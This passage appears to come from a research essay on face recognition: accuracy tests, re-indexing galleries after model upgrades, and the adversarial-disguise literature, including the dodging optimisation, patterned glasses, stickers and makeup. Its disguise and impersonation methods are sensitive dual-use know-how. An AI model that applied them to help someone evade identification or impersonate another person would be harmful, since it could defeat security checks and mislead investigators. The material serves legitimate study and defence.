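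An operator who suspects disguises could lower the threshold, as in the first section's example, but false alerts limit how far it can go. The National Physical Laboratory cites police guidance that suggested keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 in most situations. With a list of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, Corsight's overall rate is well within that limit, but the estimated rate for Black women is 0.267%, or about one in 375. Mansfield found a similar pattern in the NEC software. At 0.56, the lowest threshold he tested, 22 of the 33 volunteers who set off false alerts were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. He recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible.

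Neither test included deliberate evasion. The volunteers could wear sunglasses and sunhats, and several did, but the researchers told them to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. The stored photographs were also unusually good, because the researchers took them on the same day as the video, in even light and from the front. A custody photograph several years old would probably give lower scores, so a disguise would not have to reduce them as much to prevent a match.

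### An alert or a list of candidates

These results all concern live alerts. Searches of recorded footage or still photographs usually produce the ranked list described in the first section. According to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an account of NIST's two test modes by the vendor Neurotechnology, the examiner reading the list has to pick out the wanted person if that person is in the gallery, and otherwise reject every candidate. The Home Office says that in the UK's new national matching service "No decisions will be made by the algorithm", and that trained operators will judge its suggestions.

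Mansfield tested this kind of search too. His team took about 4,000 photographs of the volunteers with phones and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors, including selfies in any pose they liked. When the team searched each photograph against about 178,400 images, the right person came first every time.

The right person ranked first in every search, but not always with a high score. Leaving aside a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, and in 13 searches the right person scored less than that, usually because of reflections in glasses, frames across the eyes, or shadows. A threshold high enough to exclude every stranger would have missed the right person in those 13 searches. That person still ranked first each time because the strangers in that particular search scored even lower. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, but searches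 for either twin still ranked the correct one first.

To keep someone off a ranked list, a disguise has to lower their score until enough strangers outscore them to fill the list. Mansfield's software returned 200 candidates, though he suggested that 10 might be enough in practice. A shorter list gives the examiner less work but also gives a disguise a better chance. The examiner can also overlook the right face or pick the wrong one, and face paint may make the comparison harder for a person too. The 100% figure leaves out this human step. It also comes from photographs of cooperative people rather than frames from street video, so it shouldn't be taken as the success rate for identifying protesters from footage.

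In a third use, an officer photographs someone on the street with a phone and searches a database on the spot. The software in Mansfield's test returned six candidates and again always put the right person first. Mansfield points out that the officer can take another picture if glare or shadow spoils the first.

### NIST's tests on 12 million people

British trials have used lists of up to 180,000 images. For galleries of millions, the main public evidence comes from NIST. A 2014 report covered searches among 1.6 million people. By 2018, NIST had four databases with more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. Its 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, plus smaller sets of profile views, webcam pictures and less controlled photographs.

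Developers send NIST their software as a compiled program, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. The program includes both the embedding model and the developer's choice of index, and NIST does not describe how either works. The published error rates therefore cover the whole search, including any shortcuts the index takes, and an outsider can't tell whether the search missed a person because of a poor embedding or because the index skipped their entry. Shortcuts can make a search much less accurate, as NIST (2020) found with one developer's faster search.

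In the 2021 tests described in the first section, the best systems missed at least 3% of people at one false alarm per thousand searches. Some apparent misses in such tests came from faults in the data. When NIST (2021) dealt with a batch of images that included faces in tattoos, on T-shirts and in pictures on the wall behind the person, every algorithm's miss rate fell.

Results have improved since. In February 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in the test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By then NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, at one false alarm per thousand searches. That is a small fraction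 of the 2021 figure, although the two may come from different photographs. NIST's public ranking is slightly more lenient, allowing three false alarms per thousand, as Biometric Update reported in early 2024.

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. It also claimed to have cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives the company's rank but no error rates, so it doesn't show how many people the algorithm misses. The claim has some practical importance in Britain because the new national matching service will use an IDEMIA algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested for the Home Office.

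The best systems now miss only one or two people in a thousand, but NIST cautioned in 2020 that error rates this low depend on good photographs of people who cooperate. With such photographs, most genuine scores are so far above those of strangers that even the threshold for 12 million people rejects very few of them. Genuine scores from a street camera may not be as far above the threshold, so a large gallery may still give a disguised person an advantage. The NEC software in Mansfield's trial missed about one walk in nine at its default setting, even though the people it missed were trying to be seen.

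## Why a new embedding model forces re-indexing of the gallery

An operator who buys a more accurate embedding model has to recompute every stored embedding from its original photograph before searching the gallery with the new model, because the two models' embeddings of the same person don't resemble each other. Engineers call this re-indexing, or backfilling. It takes seconds for a watchlist but can take months for the largest galleries, and researchers have looked for ways to avoid it.

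### Why embeddings from two models do not match

Triplet loss and ArcFace's loss leave the orientation of the embedding space arbitrary, because they depend only on distances and angles, which don't change when the whole space is rotated. The resulting orientation depends on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the old model gives two photographs of the same man the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which score 0.8 against each other. Suppose the new model is the old one rotated by 90 degrees. It gives the same photographs (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which also score 0.8, so the new model works as well as the old one. But if the operator searches the old gallery with the new model, the first photograph's new embedding, (0, 1), scores 0 against its stored embedding, (1, 0). A stranger whose old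 embedding was (0, −1) now gets (1, 0), which scores a perfect 1 against the man's stored embedding.

Such a perfect false match is extremely unlikely with 512 numbers, because two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to a right angle, with a score usually within 0.1 of zero. The probe therefore scores about equally low against everyone, and the ranking is more or less random.

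Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, showed that even identical training doesn't produce matching embeddings. They trained ten networks with the same design, photographs and settings, and the networks were almost equally accurate. They then compared pairs of photographs of the same person, embedding each photograph with a different network. In all 45 pairings of networks, even the highest score was below 0.38, the threshold one of the networks needed to keep false matches to one in 10,000.

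Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, tested a more realistic upgrade. They trained an old model on half the people in a set of 59,000 celebrities and a new model on all of them. When they used probe embeddings from the new model to search a gallery of embeddings from the old one, they found 0.0% of the enrolled people.

Real upgrades change more than the orientation of the embedding space. Developers add training data, enlarge the network or adopt a different loss function, and the new model places some faces closer together and others further apart than the old one did. Any gain in accuracy comes from these changes in distance, because a rotation alone would leave accuracy the same.

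### What the operator has to redo

The new embeddings take little storage, about 25 gigabytes for 12 million of them. Most of the work is running every photograph through the new network. At an illustrative 1,000 images a second, one machine would process a watchlist of 10,000 in ten seconds, a gallery of 12 million in about 3.3 hours, and the 50 billion images Clearview claimed in 2024 in about 580 days. A hundred machines could process the 50 billion in six days, but they would also have to read the photographs from storage, which would total 5 petabytes at 100 kilobytes each. Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues (2023) say in *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* that the process may take months in practice.

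The operator also has to reset the threshold. The ten convolutional networks that Bhatta and colleagues trained could share one because identical training gave them nearly identical spreads of scores. A different design or training set could change the spread. In the previous section's example, strangers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.07, and a threshold of 0.42 gave about a 1% chance of a false match among 12 million people. If the new model's standard deviation were 0.08, keeping the old threshold would raise that chance to about 60%. The operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.48 to return to 1%. To find the right value, the operator can search the new gallery for people known not to be in it and see how high they score.

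Engineers must rebuild any approximate index too. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a way to keep an existing neighbour graph and repair only the entries whose links no longer fit. The method starts from the new embeddings, so engineers still have to compute all of them.

Police and border agencies have to keep searching while the gallery is re-indexed. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice in text search, which would work the same way for faces. Engineers build a second index beside the first, test it, switch searches over to it and then retire the old one. Until they retire it, they need storage for both indexes and have to make every change twice. In a police gallery, a new custody photograph would have to go through both models, and a person taken off a watchlist would have to be removed from both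 indexes. Searches don't benefit from the new model until the switch.

### When the photographs are gone

To re-index the gallery, the operator needs to have kept the photographs, because the new model takes images as input and the 512 numbers in an old embedding are not enough to reconstruct the original exactly. Keeping only the small aligned crops would save space, but a new model may need a different crop. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) compares ten networks, each of which came with its own steps for detecting and cropping faces.

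Some operators won't have the photographs. A law might require them to delete the images after enrolment, or the system's designers might have chosen to store only embeddings so that a thief who copied the database would get no pictures. These operators have to photograph people again. Bhatta and colleagues don't consider this onerous, but they have in mind systems in which people prove their own identity, such as a door lock at work, where an employee can be asked to look into the camera again. The system could even collect the new picture without asking. When the employee next arrives, the old model confirms the match and the new model embeds the same picture for the new gallery. But if the old model accepts the wrong person, the new gallery will store that person's face under the employee's name.

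A person on a watchlist won't come in for a new photograph. The operator can keep the old model running for these records until they expire, and search both the old and new galleries each time. Otherwise, the operator can obtain a new model that works with the old embeddings, or convert the old embeddings to work with the new model.

### Training the new model to fit the old gallery

Backward-compatible training, the method that Shen and colleagues proposed, fixes the orientation of the new model's embeddings during training. The old network's centres show where it places the people in its training set. The researchers froze these centres and added them to the new network's loss:

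loss = L(new centres) + λ × L(old centres)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second rises when the new network places a face far from that person's old centre, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The new network can still change how it computes embeddings, but it has to place each person's face roughly where the old network did. For people who were not in the old training set, the researchers made substitute centres by averaging the old network's embeddings of their photographs.

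The models were tested on about 130,000 photographs and video frames of 3,531 people. The tests allowed a false positive identification rate of 1% for searches and one false match in 10,000 for verification.

| Model used for the probe | Model used for the gallery | Search: enrolled people found | Verification: same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% | 77.9% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
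| New, trained to be compatible | Old | 70.7% | 80.6% |
| New, trained to be compatible | Same new model | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| New, trained independently | Same new model | 76.9% | 87.0% |

Without re-indexing the gallery, the compatible model achieved about 65% of the improvement in search that full re-indexing would have brought, but only 30% of the improvement in verification. Even after the operator re-indexes with the compatible model, searches find 74.4% of people, 2.5 percentage points fewer than with a model trained without the compatibility requirement.

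The losses grow when an operator keeps putting off re-indexing. Shen and colleagues trained three models in succession, on a quarter, half and all of the data, and made each compatible with the one before. They then searched a gallery indexed with the first model. Probes from the first model found 22.6% of people, those from the second 39.0% and those from the third 36.1%. The third model still worked with the first model's embeddings, but less well than the second did. Fully re-indexing the gallery with a model trained without the compatibility requirement would have raised the rate to 76.9%.

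Compatible training sometimes fails. When the old model was an ordinary classifier and the new one used a margin loss, the upgrade reduced the share of people found from 54.2% to 45.5%. The method also requires the old network's centres, or at least the old network itself to compute substitutes. An operator who switches to a competing vendor probably can't get either.

More recent work on the idea has mostly been in general image search. *RELAY* (2026) reports that in three upgrades, using a new model for probes with the gallery unchanged raised top-1 accuracy, the share of searches that rank the right item first, by 8.7 to 10.2 percentage points. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describes representing each image by the network's scores for the classes it was trained on, then converting a new probe's scores to fit the older model's gallery.

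### Converting the stored embeddings

Another approach leaves both models as they are and learns a map between them. An engineer runs a few hundred or a few thousand photographs through both models and calculates the map that brings the old embeddings closest to the new ones. These photographs can be of anybody, so the method works even if the operator has deleted the gallery's own photographs. In the two-number example, the map is a 90-degree turn that changes (x, y) to (−y, x). It moves the man's stored embedding from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the new model also places him.

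Converting old embeddings is fast. A linear map, which computes each new number as a weighted sum of the old ones, takes 262,144 multiplications for an embedding of 512 numbers. A processor that can do a trillion multiplications a second would convert 12 million embeddings in about three seconds and 50 billion in under four hours, not counting the time to read and write them.

A linear map can work well only if the two models arrange faces in nearly the same way. McNeely-White and colleagues claim that face models generally do. They fitted maps between all 90 ordered pairs of ten networks with different designs, training sets and losses. At a false match rate of 1%, the networks accepted an average of 96% of same-person pairs when both embeddings came from the same network. The average fell to 95% when one embedding came from another network through a linear map, and to 91% when the map could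 only rotate the space. For many pairs of networks, 256 photographs were enough to find a good rotation.

But a false match rate of 1% per comparison is very lenient, and a search of 12 million people needs a rate about 12 million times lower. At the stricter rates the researchers tried, simpler networks matched the more complex ones less well after conversion, and some pairs failed. One network was accurate by itself but converted badly to three of the others. Each step of its training compared faces with a random tenth of the people in the training set, which the researchers suspect changed the finer structure of its embeddings.

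The photographs came from two parts of the same collection, so the people used to fit the maps were presumably also in the test. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* reports a test that avoids this overlap by fitting maps on 70% of the people and testing on the rest. When embeddings from one face model were searched against those from another, the right person came first in fewer than 1% of searches before conversion and about 97% afterwards. More complicated maps did little better than linear ones.

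The 97% figure may overstate how well conversion works. The paper doesn't mention removing the probe photograph from the gallery. If it was still there, the software may often have matched the photograph to itself, as embedded by the other model, which is easier than matching a different photograph of the same person. In verification tests at a 1% false match rate, converted embeddings matched 97% of same-person pairs in one dataset, but only 89% in another and 64% in a third. These results suggest that face models strongly resemble one another, but they don't show that converted embeddings would match faces reliably at the thresholds a national gallery needs.

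McNeely-White and colleagues found that when embeddings are converted from one network to another, the weaker network generally sets the upper limit on accuracy. An accurate map from old embeddings to new ones would let an operator retire the old model, but searches would usually be no more accurate than before, because the map can't restore detail that the old model discarded.

Zhao and colleagues make a related criticism of maps for text search. A map can retain most of the new model's performance and still do worse than the old model, which makes the upgrade pointless. Developers usually report the share of the new model's performance retained, which was 95% to 99% for *Drift-Adapter* (2025), a map that converts new probes to suit an old gallery. In one typical upgrade, the share of relevant documents in the top ten was 83.4% with the old model and 88.1% with the new one, so a map had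 to retain 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old one. The best of five kinds of map retained 64%. Only one of 15 model pairs had a map that beat the old model, and the margin was negligible.

Maps between face models seem to lose much less than this, perhaps because the models have all learned the same task. But as recognisers improve, a map has to retain more of the new model's accuracy to match the old model. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the old model was so much worse than the new one that a map could have matched it in search by retaining 77% of the new model's accuracy. If an old model finds 99.0% of people and a new one finds 99.5%, a map has to retain about 99.5% of the new model's accuracy. In the test of ten networks, linear maps retained about 99% on average, at a much more lenient setting.

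Forward-compatible training converts old embeddings to suit the new model, using extra features computed from each photograph. An operator who plans to delete the photographs would have to compute and store these features first. Seo and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, tested forward-compatible training on a standard collection of object photographs. With the extra features, it delivered 62% of the improvement from full re-indexing, averaged over the changeover, compared with 28% without them. On images of pedestrians, it delivered 25% with or without them. Seo and colleagues suggest that the features didn't help there because the network that computed them was trained on pictures of objects.

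### Conversion and stolen embeddings

Easy conversion may also weaken a protection that Bhatta and colleagues proposed, which relies on the mismatch between models. If a thief steals someone's embedding, the operator re-enrols that person with another of the ten networks, and the stolen embedding no longer matches. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* argues that a thief who obtained embeddings from both networks could learn the map between them and convert the stolen one. The two findings are compatible, because Bhatta and colleagues tested only unconverted embeddings. The protection depends on whether a thief can get enough pairs of embeddings from the two networks, and a few hundred may suffice.

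McNeely-White and colleagues did something similar in practice. In an American defence research programme, two teams supplied embeddings of the same face images but withheld the images, to simulate protecting anonymous sources. The two embeddings of each image shared a random identifier, which the researchers used to pair them. They then fitted a map between the two models, without access to either, and matched faces they had never seen.

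*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate text embeddings between models without paired examples, but its results for images are only preliminary. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used a linear map to convert face embeddings into the space of a general-purpose model. Other software could then use the converted embeddings to match a face to a written description or draw a picture of it. An operator who deletes photographs but keeps the embeddings is therefore still storing sensitive information about people's faces.

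### Re-indexing while searches continue

An operator who still has the photographs can re-index gradually and benefit from the new model before the work is finished. In the simplest version that Seo and colleagues tested, the system searches the re-indexed part of the gallery with the new model and the rest with the old one, then merges the two lists of candidates by distance. If the best candidate in the old part is at a distance of 0.5 and the best in the new part is at 0.4, the candidate from the new part ranks first.

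This version has two drawbacks. Each probe has to go through both models, and a distance of 0.4 may not mean the same in both. The researchers' full method computes only the new embedding and uses a small network to convert it for comparison with the old part of the gallery. They trained this network so that photographs of the same person would be closer than photographs of different people, whichever part of the gallery they came from. The old model doesn't constrain the new one, so this method avoids the lasting loss of accuracy that comes with backward-compatible training.

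Seo and colleagues did not test faces, and their closest dataset contains pedestrians filmed by several cameras. They scored each method by how high it ranked other images of the same person. The old model scored 62.7 and the new one 77.3. Over the changeover, simple merging averaged 69.2, the full method 70.7, and backward-compatible training 66.6. A conventional rebuild would have stayed at 62.7 until the switch. In other tests, accuracy rose faster when the researchers first re-indexed the images for which the old model had the lowest confidence.

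These scores measure ranking, which suits searches of recorded footage. A live system that raises alerts also needs a reliable threshold, and during the changeover it might need a separate one for each part of the gallery. This hardly matters in practice, because a live watchlist is small enough to re-index at once.

Zhao and colleagues tested another gradual method, which uses the old index to find a shortlist and the new model to re-rank it, embedding any items the new model hasn't processed yet. In the same text upgrade, this came within about a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's performance after encoding 26.4% of the documents. For faces, at 1,000 images a second, embedding a shortlist of 200 would add about a fifth of a second to a search. Re-ranking could move someone from 150th place to first, but the search would miss the right person if the old model ranked them 201st,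 perhaps because of a disguise.

Re-ranking spreads the work out but doesn't reduce it. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers have to encode every item with the new model before they can retire the old index, whichever method they use in the meantime. In a face gallery, a record without a photograph can't be re-encoded, so the old index would have to stay until someone photographed the person again or the operator deleted the record.

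## The case that a disguise can defeat the recogniser

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study how deliberately altered inputs make trained networks fail, argue that a disguise can defeat a recogniser while leaving most of the face visible. They say an embedding depends on many image features that people barely notice, so someone who knows the network can calculate a change, called an adversarial pattern, that moves the embedding of a face away from the stored one even though an onlooker would still recognise the person.

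In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make an accurate image classifier give wrong answers. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, turned this finding into a wearable disguise. They presented it as both a security warning and a possible way for people to protect their privacy from excessive surveillance. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, survey many of the same disguises as privacy tools.

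### The dodging objective

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, treat dodging as an optimisation problem. In terms of cosine similarity, the disguiser looks for the change δ that makes this score as low as possible:

cos( f(x + M × δ), f(g) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is a photograph of the wearer, g is the photograph used to make the gallery entry, and f is the network that turns each into an embedding. M is a mask of ones and zeros that confines the change to an allowed region, such as a pair of glasses, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. A wearable disguise makes large changes to a few pixels, whereas someone altering an image file usually makes tiny changes to all of them.

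If the wearer normally scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.42, the pattern has to lower the score by more than 0.28. To impersonate someone, the disguiser replaces g with a photograph of that person and maximises the score.

A protester is unlikely to have the police's photograph. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead write the objective with the wearer's own unaltered photograph as the reference. This should often work too, because a good network places the embeddings of the two photographs close together.

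Software can search for δ with the same mathematics that engineers use to train the network. In training, they calculate how a small change in any weight affects the loss. A disguiser who has the network can keep the weights fixed and calculate how a small change in each pixel affects the score. The software then adjusts the allowed pixels slightly to lower the score, recalculates and repeats.

### Why calculated changes beat random ones

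Suppose the allowed region has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose also that each pixel has a sensitivity of 0.005, so that a change of 0.01 in its brightness, too slight to see, shifts the similarity score by 0.00005. Some pixels lower the score when they get brighter and others when they get darker. If the software chooses the right direction for every pixel, the shifts add up:

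10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.5

This would take a score from 0.70 to 0.20. If the directions are random, about half the shifts raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. What remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.005

The calculated pattern is 100 times as effective as a random one of the same strength. To match it, the random changes would have to be 100 times as large, spanning the full range from black to white.

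The advantage is smaller when the pattern covers less of the face. If only 650 of the 10,000 pixels may change, each has to change by about 0.15 to shift the score by 0.5, and people would easily see changes that large. Random changes of the same size would shift the score by about 0.02, so the calculated pattern is about 25 times as effective.

These sums treat the network as linear, so a pixel's effect stays the same however much the rest of the image changes. In a real network the effect changes, so the software keeps recalculating it. Face paint also differs from random pixels because a stripe changes many neighbouring pixels in the same way and covers the skin beneath. Improvised makeup may therefore lower a score by more than the arithmetic suggests, but the argument for calculated patterns is no reason to expect improvised makeup to work.

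Researchers disagree about why networks have this weakness. At first, some suspected that these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, were rare cases missing from the training images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, offered the linear sum as a simpler explanation, because an image with more pixels has more small changes that can add up.

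*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that the number of pixels is not the cause of adversarial examples. Its example has only two dimensions, and countless straight lines separate the two classes of images perfectly. If the classifier's line runs close to the images, a small change can push one across it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls high dimension a potential cause. For linear classifiers, it shows that adversarial examples exist when an image is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one.

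A face recogniser's decision boundary is its match threshold, while the true boundary is the point at which the picture no longer shows the same person.

### Carrying a pattern into the physical world

A disguiser controls only the object that the camera photographs, not the image itself, as *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) points out. This rules out the subtlest patterns. When Sharif and colleagues edited every pixel of a face in an image file, they fooled a network every time with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. Printing patterns and scanning them back in introduced a much larger average error of 22.9 levels per pixel.

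Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method called expectation over transformation to deal with such errors. Instead of calculating a pattern for one image, the software simulates many ways in which the camera might see it and improves the average result. For dodging, the quantity to minimise becomes

average over t of cos( f(t(x + M × δ)), f(g) )

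where t is a random transformation that might turn the object, change the light, add camera noise or distort the printed colours. The software draws new transformations at each step, so a pattern that works only under one set of conditions gains little.

As an illustration, suppose a wearer normally scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.42. These are the invented scores for three patterns:

| Pattern | Front view | Head turned | Dim light | Average |
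|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Between A and B, a method that scores only the front view would select A, which fails in the other two conditions. Averaging over all three conditions would select B, which prevents a match in each. But averaging would also rank C above B, even though C fails in dim light, so a low average score doesn't guarantee that a pattern works in every condition.

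Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognises objects, not faces. They tried to make it give each object a randomly chosen wrong label, which is closer to impersonation than to dodging. With 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the network gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. With 200 simulated objects, the average was 83.4%, but the rate was much lower for some objects.

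They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in ten. Dodging requires only a wrong answer, and by that standard the patterns succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs.

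A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally has to change the object more. Athalye and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee that the pattern will work outside the simulated range, so someone who simulated only indoor light would have little reason to trust it in sunlight.

### The printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues had already put patterned glasses on people. They chose glasses because a large change to a small area is easier to print than a faint change to a whole face, and because glasses look ordinary. They noted that heavy makeup might get past a camera but draw the attention of bystanders or the police. Someone in normal-looking glasses could also blame a failed match on chance. To make the pattern more robust, they calculated it from a set of photographs of the wearer instead of one.

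Three of the researchers wore the frames. The team tested the frames against two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Both groups included the wearers, and the researchers knew everything about both networks. They photographed the wearers in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions and slight changes of pose. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

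Each wearer had separate frames for dodging recognition and for impersonating a randomly chosen person. The table gives the share of photographs in which the frames worked. Without the frames, the networks identified the wearers correctly in every photograph.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | 100% | 88% | 48% |
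| 10 people | Second | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Third | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The frames covered about 6% of the image, except in the third wearer's tests against the smaller network. Frames of that size had failed to dodge that network in every photograph, so the researchers enlarged them to cover 10%. They suspected that the network associated glasses with this wearer, the only one of its ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs.

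Dodging was more reliable than impersonation. The threshold columns count a match only when the network's confidence is reasonably high. This makes impersonation harder but should make dodging easier, because a weak match to the wearer no longer counts as recognition.

The experiment showed that a person wearing a calculated pattern could defeat a neural network under these conditions, but not how much of the effect came from the pattern, because no session used plain or randomly coloured frames for comparison. Randomly coloured glasses, added to image files, immediately defeated the commercial system Face++ on several images. However, the third wearer's first frames show that wearing patterned glasses was not always enough.

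Both networks were also classifiers choosing among a fixed set of people, so a disguise counted as successful even if the wearer's true identity ranked second out of ten. In a ranked search of recorded footage, the same result would leave the wearer near the top of the list.

The team also tried impersonation against Face++ without knowing how it worked. They altered image files, submitted them and used the returned scores to guide the next attempt. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 submissions. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) counts this as a demonstration of a physical attack, but nobody wore printed frames in that test. In another image-file test, the team prevented an older face detector from finding faces in 19 of 20 photographs, or all 20 when they added accessories.

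### Stickers, makeup and light

Later researchers have looked for disguises that cover a more useful area, attract less attention or work on newer networks. Wang and colleagues found 40 studies of physical disguises published between 2016 and 2024. They sort them by medium, and report these strengths and weaknesses:

| Medium | Studies | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, hats and face masks | 12 | They can pass for ordinary accessories | They have to sit in a fixed place |
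| Stickers | 13 | The disguiser can choose the position as well as the pattern | People notice them |
| Makeup | 5 | It can look natural | It is hard to apply exactly, and results vary |
| Infrared light and lasers | 5 | People cannot see infrared | Many cameras filter infrared out |
| Projected or altered visible light | 5 | It can change the whole face without touching it | It needs costly equipment |

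Several of these studies tested embedding networks like those described earlier. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that printed stickers on glasses or the forehead could fool ArcFace in the physical world. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), another team projected light patterns onto the faces of 50 people and showed that two open-source systems and one commercial system were vulnerable. In the Ben-Gurion makeup experiment, a makeup artist copied a design the researchers had calculated using a surrogate model.

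Wang and colleagues consider masks better for avoiding recognition than for impersonating someone, because a mask hides the wearer's nose and mouth but leaves little chance to imitate another person's. They say the same of most infrared methods, which disrupt scattered points on the face. Designers of makeup disguises increasingly use image generators trained on photographs of real makeup, so that the calculated changes look like something a person might choose to wear.

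Most of the evidence comes from controlled settings. Wang and colleagues cite only four of the 40 studies as testing in uncontrolled conditions, for example by trying to unlock a phone. They also report that the original eyeglass frames did not work against later state-of-the-art networks.

### A weakness of learned embeddings

The strongest argument is that the weakness comes from learning embeddings at all, so developers cannot remove it by fixing a particular network. Training leaves a network's response to unfamiliar patterns unchecked, and someone who has the network can search for the patterns that affect it most and use them in a disguise.

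A theoretical result supports part of this claim. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) derived an upper limit, for a simple artificial dataset, on the average distance from an input to the nearest one that a classifier gets wrong. The limit depends on the classifier's error rate, not its design.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even a tiny share of a sphere's surface is close to nearly all the rest. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, where two random inputs are usually about 1.4 apart. If a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, the average input is at most about 0.1 from an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises that limit only to about 0.2.

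If faces behaved the same way, a recogniser could become far more accurate on ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool with a calculated change. Gilmer and colleagues don't claim to have shown this for real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. Reaching the nearest image that the recogniser gets wrong might also require faint changes across the whole picture that nobody could print or paint.

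In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues added simulated glasses, stickers and masks to photographs and attacked five face recognition networks trained as classifiers for 100 people. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the disguise prevented correct identification in at least 94% of cases for every combination of network and disguise. This suggests that the weakness is widespread, but the disguises were only digital.

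Recognisers that compare embeddings seemed even more vulnerable than classifiers. When the disguiser knew neither the network's design nor its training data, simulated glasses defeated the classifier version of one network, VGGFace, in 23% of cases and the embedding version in 79%. For FaceNet the figures were 13% and 54%. One likely reason is that a disguise fools a classifier only if somebody else scores higher than the wearer, but defeats an embedding comparison once the wearer's own score drops below the threshold.

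The comparison isn't exact because the two versions used different photographs. The team also counted every failure to recognise someone as a success for the disguise, including any that would have happened without it. ArcFace networks tended to be the most robust, so even if every learned embedding has this weakness, some may be much harder to exploit than others.

### What would have to hold outside the laboratory

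To exploit this weakness, a protester first needs the police's embedding model or a surrogate similar enough that a pattern designed on it also works against the police's model. Kilany and Mahfouz observe that developers usually keep their models' details private and may also have trained them to resist known attacks.

Wei and colleagues point out that the pattern must also survive the lens, sensor noise, colour correction and video compression before it reaches the network. They report that early patterns lost much of their effect after realistic capture, and that newer methods reduce this loss by simulating the camera as well. A distant camera may also record the face with too few pixels to preserve fine detail. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that someone facing street surveillance may have no control over the light or the distance, and left those conditions for later work.

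A disguise also has to keep working as the person moves, since a single frame in which it fails may be enough for a match. If a disguise worked in 80% of frames and each frame were independent, it would work in all of ten frames only 11% of the time. At 97% per frame, it would work in all ten 74% of the time. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true chances would probably be higher, but a person crossing a square gives the camera many different views.

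A tutorial for a crowd would need one design that works on many faces. Tong and colleagues tested shared designs by calculating a single pattern for 20 people at a time, again with full knowledge of the network. Simulated glasses succeeded between 2% and 62% of the time, depending on the network, compared with at least 98% when made for one photograph. Patterned face masks did better, at 56% to 91%. A design calculated for each person would probably work better, but then every protester would need photographs, software and help from someone who knew how to use it.

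Finally, people must be able to make the disguise and be willing to wear it in public. Conspicuous paint might attract less attention at a protest where many people wear it than in a bank. Subtler patterns are meant to leave the face recognisable to people, so an officer who knows the wearer could still identify them from the footage.

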